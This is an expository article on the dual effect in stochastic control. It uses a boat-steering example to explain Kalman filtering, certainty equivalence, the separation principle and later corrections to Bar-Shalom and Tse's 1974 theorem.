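# The Dual Effect of Control: When Acting Changes What Can Be Known

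## Estimation, control and the separation principle

An action has a dual effect when it changes both the state of the world and how accurately the agent can estimate that state afterwards. For example, someone who walks up to a road sign to read it changes their position in order to gain information. The term "dual effect" belongs to control theory, the branch of engineering that uses measurements of systems such as rockets or chemical plants to decide how to steer them. In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller facing an uncertain process has to both direct it towards an objective and disturb it to learn how it behaves.

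A controller has to estimate the state from imperfect measurements and choose actions. Much of the theory concerns whether these two parts can be designed separately. In general they cannot, because a controller might need to drive the system for a while into a region where estimation works better, even if performance is worse in the short term, according to lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal. Separate design does work for one well-studied family of problems. This section starts with that family because the dual effect is absent from it, which makes it easy to see how much depends on that absence.

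### A boat and a noisy position signal

A skipper wants to keep her boat on the centreline of a straight channel. Let x be the boat's distance from the line, in units of ten metres, positive to the right. This is the state, the quantity that matters for what happens next. (A fuller description would add heading and speed, and x would become a list of numbers.) Once a minute she shifts the boat sideways by some amount u, the control. Wind and current shift it by a further random amount v, the process noise. Together:

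next x = Fx + Gu + v

F describes how the state evolves without control, and G describes how strongly the control moves it. A boat that stays where the skipper leaves it has F = 1, and G = 1 if one unit of control moves it one unit. When x is a list of numbers, F and G are matrices and the equation has the same form.

The skipper cannot see x. Her receiver shows y = x + w, where y is the observation and w is the observation noise. Every minute, v and w each take a fresh value from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. The variance (average squared size) of v is V and that of w is N, so a large N means an inaccurate receiver.

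She wants to keep a cost low. Each minute adds Qx² + Ru² to it, where Q weights distance from the line and R weights fuel use. Because the cost is quadratic, being twice as far off the line adds four times as much. The noise means she can only minimise the expected total over the trip. To do that she needs a policy, a rule that turns everything she has observed and done so far into the next u. "Steer back by half of what the receiver shows" is a policy, but a poor one, because it ignores all the earlier readings.

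At any moment, those readings give her a probability distribution over x, called her belief. In this problem the belief is always a bell curve, so two numbers describe it completely: its centre x̂, which is the estimate, and its variance Σ, which is the expected squared gap between x and x̂. Engineers call Σ the error covariance because it is a matrix for a state with several components. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that outside this setting the belief is typically infinite-dimensional, which makes such problems hard to compute.

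### The Kalman filter

An estimator, or filter, is the part of a controller that turns past observations and actions into a belief. For the boat the best one is the Kalman filter, which takes its name from the engineer Rudolf Kálmán. It makes two moves each minute. First it predicts, before the new reading arrives:

predicted x̂ = Fx̂ + Gu

predicted Σ = F²Σ + V

Then it corrects the prediction with the reading:

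K = predicted Σ / (predicted Σ + N)

new x̂ = predicted x̂ + K (y − predicted x̂)

new Σ = (1 − K) × predicted Σ

The filter gain K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. If the prediction is uncertain and the receiver is good, K is close to 1 and the skipper relies almost entirely on the receiver. If the receiver is bad, K is close to 0 and she mostly sticks to her reckoning.

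Let F = G = V = N = 1, and suppose the initial belief has variance 1. The predicted variance is 1 + 1 = 2, the gain is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, and the variance after the reading is (1 − 2/3) × 2 = 2/3. None of these values depends on the control. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, uses the same numbers to compare staying put (u = 0) with a move of u = 2, and both actions give a predicted variance of 2 and a gain of 2/3.

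Suppose that at the start of one minute the skipper's estimate is 0 but the boat is at 0.5. The wind then pushes the boat by 0.4, and the receiver errs by −0.3. If she does nothing, the boat ends at 0.9 and the receiver shows 0.6. The prediction was 0, so the new estimate is 2/3 of 0.6, which is 0.4, and she is wrong by 0.5. If she steers by 2 instead, the boat ends at 2.9, the receiver shows 2.6, and the prediction was 2. The new estimate is 2 plus 2/3 of 0.6, which is 2.4, and she is again wrong by 0.5. The command moved the boat and her estimate by the same amount, so the error is the same in both cases.

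Running the calculation forward gives variances of 2/3, 5/8, 13/21 and so on, settling near 0.618. This calculation does not use any readings either. Mitter (1996) points out in *Filtering and Stochastic Control*, a historical survey, that the gain does not depend on the observations, so an engineer can compute it in advance, and the skipper could print all the gains before leaving harbour.

### The control law

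Suppose the fog lifts and she can see x exactly. Dynamic programming, the standard method for problems of this kind, finds how hard she should steer by starting from the last decision and working backwards. Let Q = R = 1, with the same weight on the final position. At the last decision, a control u adds a fuel term of u² now and a position term that averages (x + u)² + V at the end. The sum is smallest at u = −x/2, so she makes up half the distance. Going further would increase the fuel term by more than it reduced the position term.

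One minute earlier there is more at stake, since a boat that is off the line now will cost something this minute and again later. The quantity P keeps account of this. It is the price, per squared unit of distance, of being off the line at a given moment, with all the later consequences included. In matrix form, and with a prime for the transpose (which a reader can ignore when everything is a single number), the best control is

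u = −(R + G′PG)⁻¹ G′PF x

where P belongs to the following minute. Each minute's P comes from the next one's:

P now = Q + F′[P − PG(R + G′PG)⁻¹G′P]F

For the boat, P runs backwards through 1, 3/2, 8/5 and so on, and the fraction of the distance that she should make up, the control gain, runs through 1/2, 3/5, 8/13. It too settles near 0.618. (With every parameter at 1, the two recursions are mirror images of each other. Mathematicians call them dual, a use of the word that has nothing to do with the dual effect.)

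Then the fog comes back. At the last decision she now has only x̂, with variance Σ around it. The expected cost of a control u is

u² + (x̂ + u)² + Σ + V

Her uncertainty adds to the bill, but it adds the same amount whatever she does, so the best control is −x̂/2. She should steer as though the estimate were the truth. This holds at the earlier decisions as well, and the general law is the one above with x̂ in place of x:

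u = −(R + G′PG)⁻¹ G′PF x̂

Engineers call this property certainty equivalence: the optimal controller treats its best estimate as if it were the true state.

Certainty equivalence has been defined in more than one way. An older recipe was to replace every random quantity in the equations by its mean and solve the resulting problem. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) showed that this recipe can give different answers for the same system. A random quantity a might also be written as b², for example, and the square of the mean of b is generally not the mean of a. Their own definition avoids this problem by working out what one would do if one knew which possibility was true, for each possibility still open, and then averaging those actions. The skipper would steer by −x/2 if she knew x, and the average of −x/2 over her belief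 is −x̂/2. They proved that all problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost (LQG) are certainty equivalent in this sense.

### Why the two designs come apart

The separation principle, or separation theorem, states that for LQG problems one can build an optimal policy from two independently designed parts: a Kalman filter and the control law for a fully observed state. The formulas show most of the reason. The recursion for Σ contains F, V and N but no control or cost weight, while the control gain contains F, G, Q and R but no noise variance. The rows below show this pattern by changing one setting at a time, starting from a belief of variance 1 and with all unmentioned settings equal to 1.

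| Setting | Predicted variance | Filter gain | Variance after the reading | Control gain at the last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| u = 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Worse receiver, N = 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/2 |
| Rougher weather, V = 3 | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Dearer fuel, R = 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| Dearer deviations, Q = 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The receiver and the weather change only the filter columns, and the prices change only the last column. A skipper with a worse receiver still makes a smaller correction after a given reading, because her filter gives the reading less weight. Suppose she expected to be at 0 and the receiver shows 3. With N = 1, her estimate is 2 and her correction is −1. With N = 4, her estimate is 1 and her correction is −1/2. In both cases, the correction is −1/2 times the estimate.

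Combining separate formulas for estimation and control is optimal only if nothing is lost by ignoring how today's control affects tomorrow's estimate. As Derpich and Yüksel set it out, the expected future cost consists of a term for the boat's position, weighted by P, and a remainder that collects the effects of noise. At each step the remainder contains Σ multiplied by a weight that depends on P, R, F and G. At the boat's last decision this weight is 1/2, so with Σ = 2/3, not knowing the exact position adds 1/3 to the expected cost. The same fog adds more for a skipper who minds deviations more. But no movement of the rudder changes Σ, so the term drops out of the choice of u. If some controls led to a smaller Σ later on, the term would belong in the minimisation, and steering by −x̂/2 would in general no longer be best.

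The result depends on Σ being unaffected by the control, and there is a more basic reason for this than the cancelling of Gu in the formulas. The skipper remembers her past commands, so she can subtract their total effect from each reading. Whatever commands she gave, this leaves the reading she would have had on an unsteered boat in the same wind and with the same receiver errors. Her belief about x is therefore her belief about the unsteered boat, shifted by a known amount, and shifting a distribution does not make it narrower or wider. The argument does not need the noise to be Gaussian. Derpich and Yüksel note that for linear dynamics and linear measurements, separation also holds for other kinds of noise, though the best estimate is then no longer a linear function of the readings.

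This reasoning does not carry over directly to continuous time. With one command per minute, the first reading comes before any command has had an effect and the first command depends only on that reading, so the subtraction can be carried forward minute by minute. Continuous time has no such gap between observing and acting. A strongly nonlinear steering rule might then conceivably get more information out of the data than a linear one, and this possibility has to be ruled out. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, say that the early literature often made the mistake of assuming, without further investigation, that Σ does not depend on the control. To avoid this, they admit only control laws for which the feedback loop has exactly one solution for every possible course of the noise. They also confirm that the difficulty does not arise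 for the minute-by-minute boat.

In the definition that Derpich and Yüksel use, separation holds when some optimal control depends on the past only through the estimate, and certainty equivalence is the special case in which the controller treats that estimate as the truth. If a reef on the right-hand side of the channel makes the cost jump at x = 3, the skipper should keep further to the left the less sure she is of her position, so certainty equivalence fails. Separation still holds. She needs only x̂ to decide, because she knows in advance what Σ will be at each minute and can build it into her steering rule. The filter design is unchanged, but the steering rule now depends on how accurate the receiver is.

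Economists reached certainty equivalence before control engineers did. Klein's history of Cold War modelling, *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, traces the idea to a paint factory in Pittsburgh, where Herbert Simon and colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, working under a military research contract, wanted a rule for setting monthly production when future sales were uncertain. The factory's data could not support a full probability distribution of demand, but Simon proved in 1956 that, with a quadratic cost, the planner could treat expected sales as certain and lose nothing. The team estimated that the rule would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5 per cent a year and that the monthly recalculation took five minutes. The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil followed in 1957, and van de Water and Willems credit the idea to him and Simon. In control engineering, Mitter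 names Florentin, Joseph and Kushner as the first to solve special cases of the problem with noisy observations, and calls Wonham's 1968 treatment the definitive one. Wonham's proof covered costs more general than the quadratic, such as the one with the reef, but Georgiou and Lindquist find it marred by technical assumptions. Their own version, published in a journal in 2013, also allows noise that arrives in sudden jumps. Researchers are still studying where the separation principle holds. Blom (2025) set out to develop one for linear systems that switch at random between modes of behaviour, while *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) concerns readings that depend on the product of state and control, for which separate design is no longer optimal.

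### Knowledge and goals as separate parts

If the boat's owner decides that fuel matters more than punctual steering, someone has to recompute P, but the filter can stay as it is. The filter can also stay if a new owner prefers the left bank to the centreline. It depends on knowledge of boats, weather and receivers, so it serves any quadratic objective equally well. The controller needs only the estimate x̂ from it.

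The theorem shows that, for a class of problems, an agent can do as well as the best possible agent while keeping its model of the world separate from its goal, so that the model is the same whatever the agent wants. This supports the same picture of agents in general, but does not establish it. If it held generally, one could improve an agent's knowledge without changing its aims, or change its aims without making it ignorant. Proposals to find and edit the goal inside a trained neural network rely on something like this separation.

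It does not follow that the best agent must be built this way. On a long trip both gains settle to constants, K for the filter and L for the control, and with F = G = 1 a little algebra removes the estimate altogether:

next u = (1 − K)(1 − L) u − KL y

This rule steers the boat exactly as the two-part controller does, but it contains no estimate or goal, only two coefficients that multiply the last command and the new reading. The rule stays the same if K and L are swapped, so a skipper with a good receiver (K = 3/4) who corrects timidly (L = 1/4) gives the same commands in response to the same readings as one with a poor receiver (K = 1/4) who corrects boldly (L = 3/4). Someone who studied only the rule could work out the two numbers, 1/4 and 3/4, but could not tell which represented knowledge and which preference without learning separately how good the receiver was.

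So even in the simplest case, although one can design the controller in two parts, a particular controller may or may not contain them. The case is simple because of one assumption that is easy to overlook, that the receiver works equally well wherever the boat is.

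## What the dual effect is, and what it rules out

Suppose the skipper's receiver becomes less accurate as she moves away from the centreline. Each command then both moves the boat and affects how well she will know her position a minute later. Feldbaum worked out a theory for controllers in this situation in four papers published in a Moscow journal between September 1960 and February 1961.

Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, compared automatic control with communication theory, the study of how to get messages across noisy channels. The two fields share a good deal of mathematics, but a controller, unlike someone decoding a radio message, helps to produce the signal it has to interpret. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derives the general form of the optimal strategy, first for systems without feedback and then for systems with it. *Theory of dual control* (1961) works through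 two cases. In the first, the controller holds a linear system steady with as small a mean-square error as possible. In the second, it searches for the input that gives the lowest output when the output is a parabolic function of the input. The search problem makes the two roles of control, acting on a system and learning about it, easy to see, because a controller that always applies the input that currently seems best learns little about the rest of the curve. *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extends the strategy to systems with memory and with several inputs and outputs.

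A few years later, in *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described dual control as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with "directive ones bringing the plant to the required state". (The plant is whatever the controller controls.) The controller can alternate between experimenting and steering, but one action can also do both. For example, a single rudder command may take the skipper towards both the line and better reception.

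### The definition

Some mathematical treatments of control fix in advance what the controller will know at each moment. Van de Water and Willems objected that this leaves out the case that interested Feldbaum, in which the control may influence the information that arrives later. This possibility is the basis of the dual effect.

The definition that control theorists still use comes from two engineers in Palo Alto, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*. To apply it to the boat, hold fixed everything that chance will do: the starting position, the wind in each minute and the receiver's errors. Then compare two trips. On one the skipper gives some arbitrary list of commands, and on the other she gives none, so that u = 0 throughout. On each trip, work out the r-th moment of her estimation error, which is the average over her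 belief of the r-th power of the error:

M = E[(x − x̂)ʳ given the readings and commands so far]

The control has no dual effect of order r if M is the same on both trips, at every minute and for every list of commands, except in cases with probability zero. The full definition also covers the forecasts of M that she could have made earlier. The order r starts at 2 because the first moment is always zero, since x̂ is the mean of the belief and the errors on either side of it cancel. For r = 2, M is the variance Σ, so the control has no dual effect if Σ does not depend on past controls. A system without a dual effect is called neutral, a term that goes back to Feldbaum. The boat with the ordinary receiver is neutral at every order because steering only shifts the skipper's belief.

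The definition doesn't depend on why Σ changes. Corva notes that the cause can be a curved relation between state and reading, noise that varies with the state, or any other coupling through which the control affects the covariance. The next section covers physical examples. Derpich and Yüksel give an artificial one in which the sensor reports only the sign of the state, so the skipper sees just "right" or "left".

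Suppose her belief before she moves has mean 0 and variance 1, and that F = G = V = 1 as before. After a command u, the boat's position has mean u and variance 2. The table shows how her uncertainty changes when she receives the sign.

| Command | Chance of "right" | Variance after "right" | Variance after "left" | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| u = 1 | 0.76 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
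| u = 2 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 1.41 |

If she stays put, both answers are equally likely, so the reading is as informative as one with two possible answers can be. If she moves two units to the right, she can predict that the answer will be "right", and she learns almost nothing when it is. She learns a lot from the occasional "left", but it is too rare to make up for this. So Σ depends on u, and the control has a dual effect of order 2.

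Bar-Shalom and Tse also distinguished two ways a policy can use measurements. A feedback policy takes account of all the readings so far but plans as though no more will come, whereas a closed-loop policy also takes account of the fact that there will be more. The readings themselves can't be known in advance, but *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) explains that a closed-loop policy can use their probabilities to estimate how useful they are likely to be. A feedback policy therefore learns only passively, from whatever readings come, while a closed-loop policy can learn actively by choosing actions for what they will reveal, which Feldbaum called "active information storage". Active learning requires a dual effect, so the skipper with the ordinary receiver can't learn actively however far she looks ahead, because none of her actions would improve her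 later readings.

### Where uncertainty enters the cost

Deriving the term that uncertainty adds to the expected cost shows what happens when steering can change Σ.

The skipper has a belief with centre x̂ and variance Σ, and P is the price of being off the line in the next minute. Leaving aside for the moment any later effects of uncertainty, a command u has the expected cost

Q E[x²] + Ru² + P E[(Fx + Gu + v)²]

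Multiplying out the last square gives

(Q + F²P) E[x²] + 2GPF x̂u + (R + G²P)u² + PV

Only the two middle terms contain u. Completing the square turns them into

(R + G²P)(u + Lx̂)² − Wx̂²

where L = GPF/(R + G²P) is the control gain and W = (GPF)²/(R + G²P). The mean square of x is the square of its mean plus its variance, E[x²] = x̂² + Σ, so −Wx̂² equals −W E[x²] + WΣ. The coefficients of E[x²] now add up to Q + F²P − W, which is exactly the recursion for this minute's P. The total is therefore

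(R + G²P)(u + Lx̂)² + (P now) E[x²] + WΣ + PV

The first term is zero when she steers by −Lx̂. The second is what the boat's position costs, the fourth is what the wind costs, and WΣ is what her ignorance costs. It has a simple interpretation. If she knew x she would steer by −Lx, but she steers by −Lx̂ and misses the ideal command by L(x − x̂). Each squared unit of that miss costs R + G²P, and on average this comes to WΣ. When the state has several components the same term is

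tr{(G′PF)′(R + G′PG)⁻¹(G′PF)Σ}

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof uses this form.

With every parameter at 1, W is 1/2 at the last decision, 9/10 at the one before and 64/65 before that, and on a long trip it approaches 1. Each minute has its own WΣ. The one for the present minute is already settled when she chooses u, since Σ depends only on what has happened so far. The later ones are still open. The part of the total that u can change is

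(R + G²P)(u + Lx̂)² + the expected sum of all later WΣ

If u cannot move any later Σ, the sum is a constant and the best command is −Lx̂, which is certainty equivalence. Suppose instead that u can move them. At u = −Lx̂ the first part is at the bottom of a parabola, where a small departure costs almost nothing: halving the departure divides its cost by four. The sum will usually have a slope at that point, so a small departure in the right direction brings a gain roughly in proportion to its size. For a small enough departure the gain is larger than the cost, and the best command is no longer −Lx̂. When control theorists speak of probing, they mean a shift of this kind towards better information. (Caution is a separate reason to depart from −Lx̂, and it arises when the skipper is unsure how strongly her commands act. A later section works through both.)

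The expression is exact at the second-to-last decision because only the last decision follows it, and there steering by −Lx̂ is optimal whatever the sensor, since no later decision could use new information. At earlier decisions, the later commands also differ from −Lx̂, and the remainder loses its simple form. Bar-Shalom and Tse wrote in 1976 that the optimal solution was unknown for all but a few stochastic control problems, and that the size of the calculation ruled out finding it numerically. The skipper also can no longer print her filter gains before leaving harbour, because they depend on where she will steer.

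### The theorem of 1974 and its correction

Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem concerns problems with linear dynamics and quadratic cost, in which the readings can depend on the state in any way. It states that the optimal control is certainty equivalent for all cost weights Q ≥ 0 and R > 0 if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order. The "if" half follows from the derivation above. It was useful because it covered some problems with unusual sensors for which nobody had established certainty equivalence. A follow-up paper, *Generalized certainty equivalence and dual effect in stochastic control* (Tse and Bar-Shalom, 1975), extended the notion of certainty equivalence to arbitrary stochastic control problems.

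By the "only if" half, if a controller can treat its estimate as the truth whatever the prices, its actions have no influence on what it will know. Suppose certainty equivalence holds for every R. Take the second-to-last decision, with x̂ = 1 and P = 3/2, and vary only the price of fuel for that minute. The certainty-equivalent command is −0.60 with R = 1 and −0.27 with R = 4, and other prices give other commands. Each of these commands has to minimise the total at its own price. The sum of later uncertainty costs does not contain this minute's R, so its slope has to be zero at every one of them. These commands fill an interval, so the sum is constant there. So u has no effect on the sum, and the control has no dual effect.

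The proof stood for decades until Derpich and Yüksel found a gap in it. The certainty-equivalent command varies with R only if x̂ is nonzero. When x̂ = 0, the command is 0 for every R, and the proof does not rule out that later uncertainty depends on u and is smallest at u = 0.

Their counterexample uses the sign sensor, which works only at even times, on a trip with two decisions. At the first, the skipper's belief has centre 0 and variance 1, and the sensor shows nothing. At the second, she sees the sign, and the boat then drifts to its final position. The certainty-equivalent first command is 0 for all values of Q and R. The later cost of uncertainty is the expected variance in the last column of the table above, multiplied by W = 1/2. That column is lowest at u = 0, and Derpich and Yüksel show that this does not depend on the chosen numbers. Choosing u is equivalent to choosing where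 to cut a bell curve in two, and the expected variance within the pieces is smallest only when the cut is in the middle. With all parameters at 1, the part of the expected cost that depends on u is 0.36 at u = 0, 2.97 at u = 1 and 10.70 at u = 2. Staying put is best for position, fuel and information. Certainty equivalence therefore holds for all Q and R even though the control has a dual effect, so the "only if" half of the theorem is false.

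These aims no longer agree if the initial belief is centred at 1 and everything else stays the same. The certainty-equivalent first command is then −0.60, which would put the boat at an expected 0.4. The most informative place for the boat is still 0, where "left" and "right" are equally likely, and getting there takes a command of −1. The best command is about −0.62, a compromise between the two. Compared with the certainty-equivalent command, it lowers the expected cost by less than 0.001 out of a total of about 7, so ignoring the dual effect in this case loses almost nothing.

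Engineers rely on the half of the theorem in which the absence of a dual effect implies certainty equivalence, and that half still holds. The converse fails in the counterexample because the estimate is certain to be exactly zero when the dual effect operates, a condition that will seldom hold in practice. But the derivation also allows other kinds of exceptions, and Derpich and Yüksel found a much less contrived type.

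### Effects that the best policy never meets

Bar-Shalom and Tse's definition requires Σ to be the same for every possible list of commands, including ones that no sensible skipper would give. Derpich and Yüksel consider this far too strict. In their example the sensor shows the state exactly as long as it lies between −M and M, and adds noise outside that range. The initial position is somewhere between −A and A, and the wind never moves the boat by more than B in a minute. On a long trip with constant gains, the best skipper with perfect vision would steer so that

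next x = ρx + v

where ρ lies between −1 and 1. Under this rule the boat cannot get further from the line than M = A + B/(1 − |ρ|). With all the parameters at 1, ρ is 0.38 and M is 2.62.

A skipper with this sensor can follow the same rule, because it never takes her out of the region where she sees perfectly. No policy can do better than the best policy with perfect vision, so hers is optimal, and certainty equivalence holds. The system still formally has a dual effect, because a command larger than 2M could move the boat into the noisy region and make the next reading noisy.

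To cover such cases, Derpich and Yüksel replaced the 1974 condition with a looser one. It requires a set of policies that contains both an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one, such that switching between policies in the set does not change later estimation errors. In a weaker version, only the average squared errors must stay the same. The looser condition also compares overall averages, while the 1974 condition compared averages given each particular series of readings. Derpich and Yüksel prove that the looser condition is sufficient for certainty equivalence in the problems Bar-Shalom and Tse considered. The proof repeats the derivation of the WΣ terms within the set, where those terms are constant.

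Earlier work had already started to restrict which policies the definition considers. *Dual effect free stochastic controls* (2006) characterises the largest set of feedback laws under which the information from the observations stays fixed. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) defines the absence of a dual effect by comparing any two sets of policies. The 1974 definition is the case where one set contains only the policy that always applies zero control.

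The looser condition is a weak test as stated, because the set may contain a single policy. If the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal, the set containing only that policy satisfies the condition, so we learn nothing new. The condition is useful when we have an independent reason to think that a larger set must contain an optimal policy, as we do for the sensor with the clear region.

That example also shows that the effect can matter for one objective and not for another. Suppose the boat, the wind and the sensor stay the same, with the clear region still ending at 2.62, but fuel becomes a hundred times more expensive. A skipper with perfect vision would now correct only about a tenth of her distance from the line each minute, and the boat could wander as far as 10.5 units away, well into the noisy region. A real skipper who steered this way would sometimes lose sight of her position,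 and how often this happened would depend on her steering. So the skipper with cheaper fuel can design her steering without considering the sensor, but the skipper with expensive fuel cannot.

A recent paper by three control theorists in Stockholm adds another way for certainty equivalence to survive. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a controller that has to learn a fixed unknown number x from readings y = xu + w. If u = 0, the reading is pure noise. The larger the command, the more clearly x shows through, and with a noise variance of 1 the uncertainty after a reading is

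new Σ = Σ/(1 + Σu²)

Starting from Σ = 1, a command of 0 leaves Σ at 1, a command of 1 reduces it to 1/2, and a command of 2 reduces it to 1/5. This dependence of Σ on the command is the dual effect. Whether the controller should account for it depends on J, the expected future cost as a function of x̂ and Σ.

Suppose that J = x̂² + λΣ, where λ is a constant. An informative reading makes Σ smaller, but it also moves the estimate, so x̂² grows on average, and it grows by exactly the amount that Σ loses. With a command of 1, Σ falls by 1/2 and the average of x̂² rises by 1/2. If λ is greater than 1, learning lowers the expected later cost. If λ is less than 1, learning raises it, and if λ is exactly 1 the two changes cancel, so that the controller can disregard what its command will reveal. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under some smoothness conditions, the expected later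 cost is unaffected by information exactly when

∂J/∂Σ = ½ ∂²J/∂x̂²

which physicists know as the heat equation. The functions that satisfy it are the ones for which J is the average, over the belief, of what the future would cost if x were known exactly. In other words, a controller has no reason to reduce its ignorance when ignorance adds nothing to the bill. In the boat's problem the term WΣ is that addition, so the condition fails as soon as W is positive.

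The result covers one step at a time and takes J as given. Wang and colleagues do not show that any particular control problem produces such a J at every stage, which they say is beyond the scope of their paper. They also find a case like the sign sensor, in which the expected later cost depends on the command but is lowest at the certainty-equivalent command.

### What survives the dual effect

Two sources disagree on whether the separation principle holds when there is a dual effect, but both are right because they define separation differently. *Foundations of Value of Information* (2024) states that it does not hold, because the controller's double role couples estimation to control. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), it does hold if the estimate is the whole probability distribution of the state.

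Strong separation, which the previous section called separation, means that an optimal policy needs only the estimate x̂. Weak separation requires only that some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief. The belief includes Σ and everything else the skipper could work out about her position, so the policy can use much more information than x̂ alone.

Strong separation generally fails under a dual effect. Two skippers may have the same x̂ but different Σ because they steered differently, and the one less sure of her position may have more reason to head for better reception.

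Weak separation survives, and the reason lies in how a belief changes. When the skipper gives a command u and sees a reading y, Bayes' rule gives her new belief. For each possible position x it multiplies two numbers:

(the chance of reading y at x) × (the chance of arriving at x, given the old belief and u)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The ingredients are the behaviour of the receiver, the behaviour of the boat, the old belief and the command. The rule contains no Q, R or P, and it does not ask why she gave the command. The Kalman filter is the special case for linear dynamics and Gaussian noise.

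Two skippers with the sign sensor both start with a belief of centre 0 and variance 1. One wants to stay on the centreline and the other wants to reach the right bank. If both command u = 1 and see "right", both beliefs have centre 1.58 and variance 1.09. If the first skipper instead stays put and sees "right", her belief has centre 1.13 and variance 0.73. Her belief now differs from the other skipper's because she acted differently. Anyone who knew a skipper's commands and readings could work out her belief without knowing what she wanted. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (2022)* includes a lemma that, given the history of observations and actions, the probability distribution of the state does not depend on the control strategy.

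The belief is also all that a policy needs. It determines the expected cost of each command in the present minute. Together with the command, it determines how likely each reading is, and so how likely each new belief is. The skipper can therefore treat the belief itself as the state of a larger problem in which she observes everything, and work backwards as before:

J(belief) = the minimum over u of [expected cost now + expected J(new belief)]

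The dual effect is in the last term, where the command influences which beliefs are likely to follow. An optimal controller for any such problem can consist of two parts run in sequence. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* calls them the estimation policy, which turns the history into a belief, and the actuation policy, which turns the belief into a command. *Combining Learning and Control in Linear Systems* (2023) calls strategies of this form "separated".

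The table compares the four properties. The reef is the one from the previous section, which makes the cost jump at x = 3 without changing the receiver.

| Property | What it requires | Ordinary receiver, quadratic cost | Ordinary receiver, reef | Sign sensor, first estimate 0 | Dual effect in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Control does not change later uncertainty | Yes | Yes | No | No |
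| Certainty equivalence | The optimal policy treats x̂ as the true state | Yes | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Strong separation | An optimal policy needs only x̂ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Weak separation | An optimal policy needs only the belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The columns for the reef and the sign sensor show that neutrality and certainty equivalence can each occur without the other.

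Weak separation works in only one direction. An engineer can design the estimator without knowing the cost, since Bayes' rule doesn't involve it, but can't design the control law without knowing the estimator, because the last term of the recursion depends on how beliefs respond to commands. The dual effect generally rules out designing the control law as if the state were visible and then connecting it to an estimator.

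Weak separation also relies on having one controller that remembers everything it has seen and done. *Optimal Control for LQG Systems on Graphs* (2014) considers several controllers with different information and finds that the complete separation of estimation from control strategies no longer holds. If another skipper is steering the same boat and I cannot see her commands, then what I can infer about our position from my reading depends on how she tends to steer, and so on what she wants.

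Under weak separation, a single agent's world model is neutral only in the sense that its rule for updating beliefs does not depend on its goal. The beliefs themselves can still depend on the goal, because the goal influences the agent's actions and, under a dual effect, those actions influence how much it finds out. Two agents with the same update rule and different goals can therefore end up well informed about different things. An agent that cannot store its whole belief must also drop some features of it, and Bayes' rule does not determine which ones, because that choice depends on the cost function.

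## How an action can change later uncertainty

One line gives the skipper's variance after a reading. Statisticians call the inverse of a variance the precision, and the precision of a reading adds to that of her prediction:

1/(new Σ) = 1/(F²Σ + V) + C²/N

This is the Kalman filter's formula with one new symbol, C, which sets how strongly the state affects the reading y = Cx + w. The ordinary receiver has C = 1. A command can change Σ only by changing F, V, C or N, or by affecting whether a reading arrives. Adding Gu to the position does none of these, so it leaves Σ unchanged.

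Dropping anchor changes V. If the anchor holds the boat completely still, V falls from 1 to 0, and the variance after a reading from the same receiver falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Commands can also change F. Corva cites a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries that an action can affect how much an agent expects to learn if it switches the system from one F to another. The other ways an action can change later uncertainty work through the readings.

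### Learning how strongly a command acts

A skipper who takes over an unfamiliar boat doesn't know how far a given command will move it. Call the unknown factor b, and suppose for simplicity that she can see her position exactly. Each minute she observes how far the boat has shifted,

y = bu + noise

where the noise is the wind. She is now uncertain about b and not about her position. Dividing by the command gives y/u = b + noise/u, so doubling the command halves the typical error in what she learns about b. If the prior variance of b and the variance of the noise are both 1, the reading has precision u², and the variance of b afterwards is

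1/(1 + u²)

This is the formula from Wang and colleagues' problem. With u = 0 the variance stays at 1, so the skipper learns nothing. Each further command adds its square to the denominator. Two commands of 1 reduce the variance to 1/3, while a single command of 2 reduces it to 1/5. Direction makes no difference, so steering by 2 and then by −2 reduces the variance to 1/9 and, apart from the wind's effect, returns the boat to where it started. A skipper who is already on the centreline in calm weather hardly steers, so she hardly learns anything about b.

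The effect disappears if she already knows b, or if the unknown quantity is added to the command instead of multiplying it. Suppose a steady current of unknown strength c pushes the boat, so that next x = x + c + u + v. She can subtract x and u from the next x she observes, which leaves c + v whatever command she gave. If c also has prior variance 1, its variance after n minutes is 1/(1 + n) regardless of her commands, so she can learn about the current passively.

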